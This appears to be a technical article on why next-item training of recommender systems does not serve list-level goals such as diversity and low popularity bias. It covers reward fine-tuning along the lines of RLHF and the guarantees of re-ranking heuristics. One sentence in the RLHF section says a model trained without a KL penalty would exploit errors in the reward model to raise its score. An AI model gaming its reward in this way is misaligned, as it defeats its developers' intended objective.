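# Misalignment between training data and target metrics in recommender systems, and fine-tuning against a reward as a remedy

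## What recommenders are trained on and what they are judged by

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items, such as films, songs, products or news articles, for a user from a catalogue too large to browse. Research on these systems began in the early 1990s, and much of it relies on the observation that people's past behaviour predicts their later behaviour, even without descriptions of the items. If most viewers of *The Matrix* also watched *The Terminator*, then *The Terminator* is a sensible suggestion for someone who has seen only *The Matrix*.

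The field stayed small until the Netflix Prize, a competition that ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings. *Effective and Efficient Transformer Models for Sequential Recommendation* (Petrov, 2025) describes matrix factorisation, the approach that dominated for years afterwards. This method treats the data as a mostly empty table, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and estimates the missing values. The table does not record the order of interactions, so it cannot show that a phone case makes sense after a phone purchase but not before, or that someone who played pop ten years ago now plays rock.

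Sequential recommenders learn from an interaction log, which records the items each user clicked, watched, bought or rated, and they take the order of those interactions into account. Researchers often use a public log called MovieLens-1M, which has about a million ratings of 3,416 films by 6,040 users.

### Predicting the next item

The usual way to train on a log is next-item prediction. Given a user's history $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n$, the model estimates for every item $v$ in the catalogue the probability

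$$P(h_{n+1} = v \mid h_1, \dots, h_n)$$

and training adjusts the model so that the item that actually came next gets a high probability. Nobody has to label anything. Cut a history at any point and the next entry is the answer.

Language models learn from text in almost the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so recommender researchers borrowed their architecture, the Transformer. Its central mechanism, self-attention, represents each element of a sequence as a weighted mixture of other elements and learns the weights from data. The same network can process a viewing history when item numbers replace the words.

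Two models built this way are the standard points of comparison. SASRec, which *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (2018) introduced, reads the history from left to right. At each position, it learns to predict the next item from only the current and earlier ones. *BERT4Rec* (2019) introduced a model that uses the items on both sides of a position. Training replaces some items in a history with a mask symbol, and the model learns to recover them. To make a recommendation, the system adds a mask at the end of the history and the model predicts which item belongs there.

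Published comparisons disagree on whether BERT4Rec or SASRec is more accurate. The BERT4Rec paper reported a win on all four of its datasets, but across 134 comparisons in 40 peer-reviewed publications, Petrov counted 86 wins for BERT4Rec, 32 for SASRec and 16 ties. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) concluded that BERT4Rec reaches state-of-the-art accuracy only after enough training. The original code's default settings stop training far too early, and Petrov needed up to thirty times the default training time to reproduce the published figures. A claim that a new method beats BERT4Rec therefore means little unless one knows how long BERT4Rec was trained.

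### Four measures, computed on one list

Researchers without access to a live service test a recommender on old logs. They commonly hide the last item in each user's history, train on the rest, and check where the model ranks the hidden item. This is a stand-in for showing recommendations to real users, and Petrov acknowledges that its results do not always match those of live experiments.

Suppose a system recommends three films, and the film the user watched next, according to the log, was B.

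| Position | Film | Genres | Interactions in the training log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | action | 900 |
| 2 | B | action, comedy | 500 |
| 3 | C | drama | 100 |

The simplest accuracy measure is hit@K, the share of test cases in which the recorded next item is among the first $K$ results. Here hit@3 is 1 and hit@1 is 0. With one hidden item per user, hit@K equals recall, and some papers call it that.

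NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of position. In general it adds up the relevance of the first $K$ results, with a discount that grows down the list, and divides by the best total any ordering could reach:

$$\text{NDCG@}K = \frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{IDCG@}K}, \qquad \text{DCG@}K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of the item at position $i$ and IDCG@K is the DCG@K of the ideal ordering. When exactly one item counts as relevant, the formula shrinks to $1/\log_2(p+1)$ for a recorded item at position $p \le K$, and to zero if the item is missing. Film B sits at position 2, so NDCG@3 is $1/\log_2 3 \approx 0.63$. At the top it would have earned 1, at position 3 it would have earned 0.5. Both accuracy measures are blunt in one respect: ten films the user would have loved score nothing if the recorded one is absent.

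Diversity needs a measure that compares the items with each other. Intra-list distance (ILD) does so pair by pair. Petrov and Macdonald (2024), in *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning*, compute it from genre labels as

$$\text{ILD@}K = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i=2}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} d(g_i, g_j)$$

where $g_i$ is the item at position $i$ and $d$ is the cosine distance between two genre vectors, 0 for identical labels and 1 for labels with nothing in common. A and B share one genre, which puts them $1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.29$ apart. C is at distance 1 from both. The distances sum to 2.29, and dividing by $3 \times 2$ gives 0.38. A list of $K$ items has only $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so this version comes to half the average distance and can never exceed 0.5, which is worth remembering when reading reported values. Replace the drama with a second pure action film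 and ILD drops to about 0.10, while hit@3 and NDCG@3 do not move at all. The measure is also only as good as the labels: two films with the same genres count as identical, however little they have in common on screen.

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend what everyone already knows. PCOUNT is the average popularity of the recommended items, and nPCOUNT divides it by the PCOUNT of a system that recommends only the most popular ones:

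$$\text{nPCOUNT@}K = \frac{\text{PCOUNT@}K(\text{model})}{\text{PCOUNT@}K(\text{most popular items})}$$

The three films above have an average of 500 interactions. If the three most popular films in the catalogue have 1,000, 900 and 600, their average is about 833 and nPCOUNT@3 is 0.6. A lower value means less bias. Unlike ILD, nPCOUNT is a plain average over items, so one can compute each item's share without the rest of the list.

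Petrov and Macdonald tested BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M and measured a hit@10 of 0.29, an NDCG@10 of 0.16, an ILD@10 of 0.27 and an nPCOUNT@10 of 0.32. A system that recommended only the most popular films had an NDCG@10 of just 0.018, but its ILD was 0.32, so its recommendations covered a wider spread of genres than BERT4Rec's.

### From the catalogue to the screen

Large services usually use several models in sequence. A fast retrieval model cuts the catalogue down to hundreds of candidates, a slower ranking model orders them, and a re-ranking step may then reorder or select among them for a further goal such as variety. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures from recent systems, including one retrieval model at the Chinese shopping site Taobao that passes 1,500 candidates to its ranker and one at Pinterest that passes 100. Other systems use a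 single model for all of these steps. OneRec, at the video platform Kuaishou, generates 512 candidates per request and can show the first few directly to the user, although Kuaishou has also run it with a separate model that chooses among the 512.

Which metric matters depends on the model's role. A retrieval model succeeds if the right item is anywhere among its candidates, so hit@K with a $K$ of several hundred is the natural test. NDCG@10 is more informative for a model whose top results are shown directly to users.

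Models also differ in how they refer to an item. SASRec and BERT4Rec store a learned vector for every item, turn the user's history into another vector, and score each item by the dot product of the two. This is practical for a few thousand films but harder for YouTube, which according to Petrov has more than a billion videos. By comparison, the language model BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens.

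A generative recommender produces its recommendations as a sequence of tokens, and in many recent systems those tokens spell out a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes that names an item. In the setup of Chen and colleagues each item has three codes. An algorithm first turns the item's text description into a vector and finds the closest of 256 reference vectors, which gives the first code. The second code approximates what the first left over, and the third approximates what then remains. Items with similar content therefore share their leading codes. The language model learns these codes as additional vocabulary and generates them one after another, so an item's score is

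$$\log \pi(i \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{3} \log \pi(c_l \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{l-1})$$

where $x$ is the user's history and $c_1, c_2, c_3$ are the codes of item $i$. If the model gives the three codes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the item's probability is 0.04. Three codes with 256 values each allow almost 17 million combinations, while the smallest catalogue in the study holds 3,459 items, so the system permits only combinations that name a real item. A beam search, which extends the most promising partial codes in parallel, then returns approximately the highest-scoring items.

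The model is generative in that it generates an item's name one code at a time, but it still scores each item without regard to what else is on the list. Making each item on the list depend on the items chosen before it is a separate design decision.

### What "misalignment" means here

A log is close to ideal training material for an operator who wants accuracy, because the model is tested on predicting the next recorded item and the log contains many examples of this. If the operator also wants variety, or fewer bestsellers, the log contains no examples of the lists the model ought to produce. Objective misalignment is this kind of gap between what a model learns to do from its training data and the metric or goal its operators want it to serve.

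Writers on AI safety often use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system pursues goals of its own, but objective misalignment does not imply this. A recommender that fills the screen with ten near-identical action films is doing what it was trained to do, since all ten may be likely next choices.

The narrower usage has a precedent in research on language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the standard training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To correct this, they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

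1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number $r$ such that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance.
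3. The language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step the quantity to maximise is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from step 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. Without this penalty, the model would learn to exploit errors in the reward model to get higher scores. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

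Petrov and Macdonald saw the same problem in recommendation. Logs are abundant, like web text, but nobody has a collection of ideal diverse lists, one for each user, just as instructive dialogue is scarce. Compiling such a collection by brute force is infeasible. The 3,416 films of MovieLens-1M give about $2 \times 10^{35}$ ordered lists of ten, and finding the best one for a user would in general mean scoring them all. The usual workaround is to train for accuracy and re-rank afterwards, but Petrov and Macdonald object that there is no evidence that such heuristics come close to the best possible list. They proposed applying the RLHF approach to GPTRec, a recommender that builds its list item by item.

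The analogy does not hold for the second step. No formula can distinguish a helpful answer from an unhelpful one, so Ouyang and colleagues had to hire about 40 people and train a network to predict their preferences. The network was correct about 70% of the time for people whose judgements it had not trained on. Petrov and Macdonald assume that the operator already knows the target metric and can calculate it. Their reward is NDCG plus a weighted second term, either ILD or negative popularity. They calculate it from the list, the recorded next item, the genre labels and the item counts, so they need no labellers or reward model, and the reward has no prediction error. The operator must still choose the metric and the weight, and no training method can correct a poor choice.

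The first step also differs. InstructGPT started from demonstrations of the behaviour its makers wanted, but GPTRec has no such demonstrations. It begins by imitating an ordinary recommender trained for accuracy, so anything it learns about diversity or popularity has to come from the reward.

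## Why next-item prediction ignores the list as a whole

A recommender that has learned its training task perfectly outputs, for every item $v$, the exact probability $p_v$ that the user picks $v$ next. Accuracy measures still don't reward even this model for recommending a varied list, because they add up a separate score for each item.

### The best list under hit@K

Since each test case has a single recorded next item, two items on a list can never both be the right one, and their chances of scoring a hit do not overlap. For a list $L$ of $K$ items,

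$$\mathbb{E}[\text{hit@}K] = \sum_{v \in L} p_v$$

The sum is largest when $L$ contains the $K$ most probable items, however alike they are.

Suppose a user's next film is one of six dramas, with probability 0.10 each, or one of four comedies, with probability 0.08 each, and the rest of the catalogue shares the remaining 0.08. The user has an almost one-in-three chance of watching a comedy next, but the list of five with the highest expected hit rate, 0.50, contains only dramas. Swapping one drama for a comedy would lower the expected hit rate by only 0.02, but hit@5 doesn't reward the added variety. The best list would be all drama even if each drama were only 0.001 more likely than each comedy.

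NDCG@K behaves the same way. Its expected value is $\sum_i p_{g_i}/\log_2(i+1)$, where $g_i$ is the item at position $i$, so the list that maximizes it has the same films, in descending order of probability. Putting a comedy in fifth place lowers the expected value by less than 0.008.

In *Loss Functions for Top-k Error*, Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2015) proved the general result for image classifiers that may guess $k$ labels. A classifier is most accurate when it guesses the $k$ most probable labels, and its accuracy is then the sum of their probabilities. They also proved that minimising the softmax loss, which BERT4Rec uses, leads to this choice for every $k$ at once, because the scores that minimise it are the logarithms of the true probabilities plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any probabilities. Real recommenders have neither, but more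 data and larger networks should bring them closer to the all-drama list.

### When a second drama is worth less than the first

Adding up the probabilities of the items in a list correctly gives the chance that the list contains a single recorded choice, but it is a poor measure of how well the list serves someone looking for a film. If the list is five dramas, a person in the mood for comedy finds nothing, and someone who wants a drama may need only two or three of them to find a good one.

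Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, turned this intuition into a model. The user is in the mood for exactly one genre, genre $t$ with probability $m_t$, and likes each film of that genre independently with probability $q$. If the list has $n_t$ films of genre $t$, the chance that the user likes at least one of them is

$$1 - \sum_t m_t (1-q)^{n_t}$$

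Suppose a user is in the mood for one of two genres, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and likes each film in that genre independently with probability $q = 0.5$ and no films in the other. If a list has five films from the more likely genre, the chance that the user likes at least one is 77.5%, and on average the user likes 40% of the list. Replacing one film with one from the other genre lowers that average to 34% but raises the chance that the user likes at least one film to 85%.

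Although Hit@K needs only one match, a fifth drama adds as much to the expected hit rate as the first, because each test case has only one right answer. For measures that count matches, such as precision, the same would hold even with several recorded choices per user. The expected number of matches is the sum of each item's chance of matching, even when the choices depend on each other.

In the simplest version of their model, Peng and colleagues proved that the most accurate list contains a single genre. The list most likely to contain something the user likes approaches equal shares of all genres as it gets longer, even if the user strongly prefers one. This difference depends on how much of the list people use. In a simulation where users were in the mood for one genre with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and could benefit from up to five of ten recommendations, the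 best list again came entirely from the favourite genre.

They also tested the idea on the reading histories of 206 GoodReads users. Lists that covered each reader's range of interests were less accurate than lists built for accuracy, but their best book matched the reader more closely. The test used similarity between learned vectors in place of readers' opinions, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that readers were happier.

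### Lists that match a user's mix of interests

Research on calibration provides evidence from larger catalogues. A calibrated list contains genres, or other categories, in roughly the same proportions as the user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, introduced the idea with the example of a user who has played 70 romance films and 30 action films. If the system has no other information, guessing "romance" every time is right 70% of the time, whereas guessing at random in the user's proportions is right $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time.

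Knowing more about individual films does not necessarily make the list more balanced. Steck estimated from MovieLens-20M, a larger dataset from the same source as MovieLens-1M, that the most probable film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. The user prefers romance to action by a factor of $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$. The tenth romance film is therefore slightly more probable than the most probable action film, so the most accurate list of ten contains no action films.

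Steck then trained a matrix factorisation model for accuracy on the same data and compared the genres in about 140,000 users' histories with those in their recommendations. Among the 10% of users with the worst match, documentaries made up about 3% of plays but almost never appeared in the top 50. Steck measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the proportions agree. Reordering the recommendations with a small weight on calibration cut the average divergence of the top ten from 0.677 to 0.465, while recall@10 stayed at 0.209. Lists with quite different genre mixes can therefore be equally accurate, so training for accuracy does not favour the better mix. Near-complete calibration, however, lowered accuracy: at a divergence of 0.054, recall@10 had fallen to 0.090.

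The right amount of variety depends on assumptions about users that cannot be verified from a log of single choices. In an earlier version of their paper, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) worked through Steck's example assuming that a film's value to the user follows an exponential distribution. If the user watches only one film, the best long list is then 70% romance and 30% action. The later model, in which users either like or dislike a film, gives the two genres equal shares.

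Calibration also differs from diversity. With only two genres, the most diverse list is split evenly between them for every user. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) review 53 papers on calibration and point out that it can reduce diversity for someone who has only watched one genre. Calibration can also preserve interests the user gave up years ago.

### Scoring the whole list

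An operator who wants variety as well as accuracy needs a measure of the whole list. Petrov and Macdonald write it as $R(h, g)$, where $h$ is the user's history and $g = (g_1, \dots, g_K)$ is the list. In the example of the user with the dramas and comedies, $R$ is the expected hit rate plus 0.3 times the intra-list distance, and every film has a single genre.

| List of five | Expected hit@5 | ILD@5 | $R$ |
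|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dramas | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 dramas, 1 comedy | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 3 dramas, 2 comedies | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 dramas, 3 comedies | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 1 drama, 4 comedies | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The first comedy raises $R$ by 0.04, the second raises it by 0.01, and the third lowers it by 0.02, although all three have the same probability. This is a problem for the Top-K strategy, which scores every item separately and recommends the $K$ items with the highest scores. If the comedies all score below the dramas, the list is all drama. If they all score above the dramas, the list has four comedies and one drama, which is the worst list in the table.

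A scorer could still output the best list by giving high scores to three particular dramas and two particular comedies. But the six dramas are interchangeable here, so the model would have to work out the whole list first and then choose scores that reproduce it. Generating the list one item at a time, with each choice conditioned on the earlier ones, removes the need for this. Petrov and Macdonald call this approach the Next-K strategy.

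Popularity is easier to handle because it is a plain average over items. If $R$ is the expected hit rate minus a popularity penalty, the operator can subtract each item's share of the penalty from its probability and still recommend the $K$ items with the highest resulting scores.

Training a model to raise $R$ is also difficult because networks usually learn by gradient descent, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A small change in the parameters usually doesn't change the recommended list, so $R$ stays constant until two items trade places, and then it jumps. Hit@K jumps in the same way, but for Hit@K the softmax loss is a smooth substitute with the same best list, and the log contains the item whose probability should rise.

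Supervised learning could do the same for $R$ if one had the ideal list $\hat g$ for each history, meaning the list with the highest $R(h,g)$. The model would learn to reproduce it item by item, as a language model learns to reproduce text, by minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \pi(\hat g_i \mid h, \hat g_1, \dots, \hat g_{i-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the next item on the list. But nobody has these lists, and a brute-force search cannot find them. A computer that scored a billion lists per second would need roughly $7 \times 10^{18}$ years to get through every ordered list of ten films from MovieLens-1M for one user. Ignoring the order of the films divides the count by about 3.6 million, which is not nearly enough.

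Petrov and Macdonald note that an existing recommender could supply the training lists only if it performed at least as well as the model one hopes to train, and anyone who had such a recommender would hardly need the new model. Supervised learning is therefore impractical here, because it needs as training examples the same lists it is supposed to produce.

Some list-level goals can be trained for without examples of ideal lists. For calibration, the target is the genre shares in the user's history. *DACSR* (2022) proposes a sequential recommender whose training loss includes a term for the mismatch between these shares and those in the recommended list, so the network can learn to reduce it directly. Most of the papers that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed instead adjust the list after training. Where a goal has neither a known target nor a smooth substitute, training still lacks the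 ideal lists it would need.

### What earlier recommenders put in the log

So far $p_v$ has been the true probability of the next recorded choice. That probability itself depends on what the service displayed. If users can only choose from what they see, then

$$P(v \text{ recorded}) = P(\text{service shows } v) \times P(\text{user picks } v \mid \text{service shows } v)$$

Suppose users pick each of two comedies 20% of the time they see it. The old recommender showed the first on half of all visits and the second on 5%. In the log, users therefore chose the first on 10% of visits and the second on 1%, so a model that fits the log perfectly ranks the first far above the second.

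This distortion is called exposure bias. In *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) point out that without a record of what the service displayed, a model cannot tell an item the user never saw from one the user did not want. The usual correction weights each interaction by the inverse of the item's chance of being displayed. In the example, $0.10/0.5$ and $0.01/0.05$ both give 0.2, the correct value. Most logs omit these chances, so Huang and colleagues estimate them from assumptions, such as that services tend to show similar items together. Even a perfect correction would repair only the individual probabilities, and the most accurate list would still be the $K$ items with the highest probabilities.

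A large part of the activity in some logs comes from recommendations. Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released Yambda-5B, a dataset from the streaming service Yandex.Music that labels the origin of each event. Of its 4.65 billion listens, 48.7% came from recommendations.

*Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji et al., 2023) describes how MovieLens, a film recommendation website, collected ratings from 2015 to 2018. New users first distributed points among groups of films. They then rated at least 15 films from a small pool of mostly well-known titles that matched those points, before getting recommendations from a much larger pool. About 90% of a user's first 15 ratings fell into three genres, as did 73–75% of the last 15. A model trained on these histories learns narrow tastes that the sign-up procedure partly produced. MovieLens-1M comes from an older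 version of the site, so the exact figures do not apply to it.

Clicks also depend on the rest of the page. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes the effect of frequent display from that of competition, which arises when some items tend to appear next to popular alternatives and others next to unpopular ones. A next-item log omits the other items on the page, so a model trained on it cannot account for the competition. Random placement would help, and KuaiRand, a public log of short videos, includes videos that the platform inserted at random. But *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) notes that the KuaiRand viewing histories it uses as inputs still come from the ordinary recommended feed.

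Popular items make up most of the training examples. In the Yandex data, a small number of tracks dominate, while many others have only one or two interactions, so a model has little evidence of who might enjoy them. Popular items are also the safest guess when a user's history is a poor guide to their taste. SASRec's top-ten lists on the full dataset covered only about 2% of the catalogue, against 82% for random recommendations. The old recommender can add to the imbalance. For example, from late 2014, MovieLens ranked films by a score that gave 10% of the weight to recent popularity. The next model then trains on the choices that such rankings produced.

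### Variety across a session

One could object that logs do contain variety. People who watch several dramas often turn to a comedy, and a model trained on whole sessions or pages could learn to reproduce that mix.

The objection is right that the model contains information about the user's mix of interests. In the drama and comedy example, it assigns the comedies a combined probability of 0.32. Steck illustrates this with a model that first draws a genre and then a film from that genre. If users choose this way, drawing recommendations at random according to the trained model's probabilities preserves their mix of interests, whereas ranking films by probability loses it. However, random drawing lowers accuracy because improbable films sometimes end up near the top.

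A session also differs from a list of recommendations because the user watches each film in a session before choosing the next, whereas the films in a list are alternatives. After a crime drama, the film a user is most likely to watch next may be its sequel, but the sequel is a poor second suggestion for someone who dislikes crime dramas. Petrov and Macdonald had ordinary next-item models build lists by adding each recommendation to the history as if the user had watched it. One of these models, SASRec, had an NDCG@10 33.7% lower with this method than when it ranked all items at once. A model trained on complete sessions might still do better.

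Session data also reflect the old recommender's influence. Fan and colleagues shuffled the order of the training histories and found that SASRec's average hit@10 fell from 0.103 to 0.060. They attribute the original order's usefulness largely to the sequence in which MovieLens presented films, since about half of its users entered all their ratings within a single day. An apparent change of mood during a session may therefore reflect only the order in which the website displayed films.

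Training on whole pages would give the model lists of alternatives to imitate, but because an earlier recommender composed those pages, the model would learn that system's level of variety. This may be enough for an operator who is content with the existing mix. An operator who wants more variety or fewer bestsellers than the log contains has to compare lists by $R$, either when choosing among a trained model's candidates or during training.

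## Re-ranking after training: which guarantees exist and where they stop

Re-ranking pursues a list-level goal with less computation than fine-tuning, because it leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses a better list from the items the model already scores highly. For several re-ranking heuristics, there is evidence that they come close to the best possible list, some of it dating back to 1978. Petrov and Macdonald distrust re-ranking because they see no such evidence, but their objection is too broad. One of the two heuristics they used as baselines can find the best list exactly. They have a stronger case against the other, maximal marginal relevance.

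### How common re-rankers choose

Greedy popularity re-ranking lowers each item's score according to its popularity and then takes the highest remaining scores. In its simplest form the new score is

$$s(v) = p_v - \lambda \cdot \text{pop}(v)$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for item $v$, $\text{pop}(v)$ is the item's popularity relative to the most popular item, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Suppose $\lambda = 0.02$. A film with a probability of 0.05 and a popularity of 0.9 drops to 0.032, behind a film with a probability of 0.04 and a popularity of 0.1, which keeps 0.038.

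When hit rate is the accuracy term, this sort finds the best list because popularity is a plain average over items. With NDCG, a plain sort is no longer enough, but matching items to positions is a standard assignment problem that a computer can solve exactly. If a fine-tuned model beats such an exact re-ranker, the cause must lie in the relevance scores or the weighting, because the re-ranker already finds the best list for the scores and weighting it is given.

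Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced for search results in 1998, builds the list one item at a time. If $S$ is the set of items already on the list, the next item is

$$\arg\max_{v \notin S} \Big[ \lambda \, \text{rel}(v) - (1-\lambda) \max_{u \in S} \text{sim}(v,u) \Big]$$

where $\text{rel}$ is relevance to the user and $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of two items. The first pick is simply the most relevant item. Say it is a comedy-horror film and $\lambda = 0.5$. A pure comedy with relevance 0.9 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it and scores $0.45 - 0.35 = 0.10$. An unrelated drama with relevance 0.3 scores 0.15 and takes second place.

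A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets of items that favours sets with dissimilar vectors. Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIGE-GR*, a paper from Meta, give a version for building lists greedily. The candidate for position $t$ gets its relevance score plus

$$\log \frac{\det M_t}{\det M_{t-1}}$$

where $M_t$ is the table of dot products between the vectors of all items on the list, including the candidate, and $M_{t-1}$ is the same table without the candidate. Every vector has length one. The determinant of such a table is the squared volume of the box that its vectors span. The added term is therefore the logarithm of the squared distance from the candidate's vector to the nearest combination of the earlier ones. It is 0 for a candidate at right angles to everything on the list and falls without limit as the candidate approaches a mixture of earlier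 items.

This makes a DPP stricter than MMR in one respect. If the list already has a comedy and a horror film, MMR compares a comedy-horror film with each one separately, and the similarity is only 0.71. A DPP with the same genre vectors gives the film a score of $-\infty$, because its vector is an exact mixture of the other two.

Large services also use cruder rules. One example in the LIGE-GR paper subtracts a constant $c$ from a video's score if the previous video is in the same category, $0.37c$ if one other video separates the two, and $0.14c$ if two others do.

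### What greedy selection can guarantee

MMR, the DPP score and the gap rule all work greedily, adding the item that looks best at each step and never reconsidering it. How far the resulting list falls short of the best possible one depends on how an item's value changes as the list grows.

The classic result applies to objectives that are monotone and submodular. An objective $F$ is monotone if adding an item to a list never lowers $F$, and submodular if adding an item to a list raises $F$ by no more than adding it to any part of that list would. One example is the chance that a user likes at least one recommended film, since another drama raises this chance less when the list already has four.

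Let $O$ be the best list of $K$ items and $S$ the items chosen so far. Adding all of $O$ to $S$ would bring the value to at least $F(O)$. Because gains shrink as a list grows, the separate gains of the items in $O$ must sum to at least $F(O) - F(S)$, and the largest of them is at least $1/K$ of that. Each greedy step therefore closes at least $1/K$ of the remaining gap, and after $K$ steps

$$F(O) - F(S_K) \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^K F(O) \le \tfrac{1}{e} F(O)$$

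Greedy selection thus reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best value, and at least 65% for a list of ten. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978. For submodular objectives in general, guaranteeing more is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

*Re-ranking Based Diversification* (Puthiya Parambath, 2019) shows that this bound applies to many recommender re-rankers, including some that give diminishing credit for covering the same genre again. The paper also applies a sharper version, $(1 - e^{-\alpha})/\alpha$, where the curvature $\alpha$ measures how much of an item's value can disappear once the other items are on the list. The guarantee is 95% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and falls to the usual 63% at $\alpha = 1$. More weight on diversity raises the curvature, so the guarantee is strongest when re-ranking changes the list least.

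Intra-list distance behaves the other way round. A new item adds its distance to every item already chosen, so its contribution grows with the list, and the 63% result does not apply. Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, found a guarantee for this case. Their objective is

$$f(S) + w\,D(S), \qquad D(S) = \sum_{\{u,v\} \subseteq S} d(u,v)$$

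where $f$ is relevance, either a plain sum or any other monotone submodular function. For lists of fixed length, $D$ is ILD times a constant. The distance $d$ must be a metric, which requires the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two items is never longer than a detour through a third. Their algorithm adds the item with the largest value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(S \cup \{v\}) - f(S)\big] + w \sum_{u \in S} d(u,v)$$

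so it counts only half of the gain in relevance but all of the gain in distance.

The triangle inequality does the main work in the proof. Two items that are far apart cannot both be close to a third, so whatever the algorithm has chosen, some unused item from the best list $O$ is still fairly far from it. After $i$ picks, the next one gains at least

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}f(O) - \tfrac{1}{2}f(G)\Big] + \frac{i}{K(K-1)}\, w\,D(O)$$

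where $G$ is the finished greedy list. Summing over $i = 0, \dots, K-1$ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f(G) + w\,D(G) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} f(O) - \tfrac{1}{2} f(G) + \tfrac{1}{2} w\,D(O)$$

and moving $\tfrac{1}{2}f(G)$ to the left shows that $G$ has at least half the value of $O$. Halving the relevance gain is what makes the two sides match. With the full gain, the same steps would guarantee only a quarter.

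A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to beat one half for every metric. *Improved Approximation Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Search-Diversification Problems* (Abboud, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that such an algorithm would contradict a conjecture about how hard it is to find hidden clusters in random graphs.

### Where MMR falls outside these results

MMR differs from the method of Borodin and colleagues in two ways. It counts relevance in full, and it considers only the most similar item already on the list, whereas their method adds up the distances to all the items on it. The second difference can make the resulting list much worse.

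Suppose a service has many equally relevant films in two groups, action and romance. Any action film is at distance 1 from any romance, two action films are 0.02 apart, and two romances are 0.01 apart. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality. For a list of ten, MMR first takes one film from each group. Every remaining film now has a near-duplicate on the list, but action films are slightly further from theirs, so MMR fills the other eight places with action films. The total distance over all pairs is 9.72. Five films from each group would give 25.3, and the algorithm of Borodin and colleagues finds that list, because after two action films and one romance it takes another romance, which is far from two films on the list rather than one. As lists get longer, MMR's share of the best total falls towards about 4%, and this limit is lower when the films within each group are closer together.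 MMR therefore cannot guarantee any fixed percentage of the best total on this objective.

Borodin and colleagues knew of no theoretical justification for MMR, although they regard their own algorithm as a natural extension of it. Puthiya Parambath counts MMR among the submodular re-rankers, using an objective that penalizes each item for its similarity to the most similar other item in the list. A list with three copies of one film shows that this objective is not submodular. Adding the second copy brings two penalties, because both copies now have a duplicate, but adding the third brings only one more. The third copy therefore adds more to the objective than the second, which cannot happen with a submodular objective.

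MMR does have a guarantee for a different goal, in which diversity is measured by the minimum spanning tree, the smallest total length of links that connects all the items on the list. *Result Diversification by Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms with Theoretical Guarantees* (Qian, Liu and Zhou, 2021) surveys results for this and other measures of diversity. The greedy rule it describes adds the item with the highest sum of relevance and weighted distance to its nearest neighbour on the list. This is MMR with similarity rewritten as distance, and it reaches at least $1/(3 \log K)$ of the best value. For ten items, the guaranteed share is at most about 15%.

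Petrov and Macdonald's objection therefore holds for MMR and ILD, the metric they use, but not for greedy re-ranking in general.

### Three films and a broken triangle

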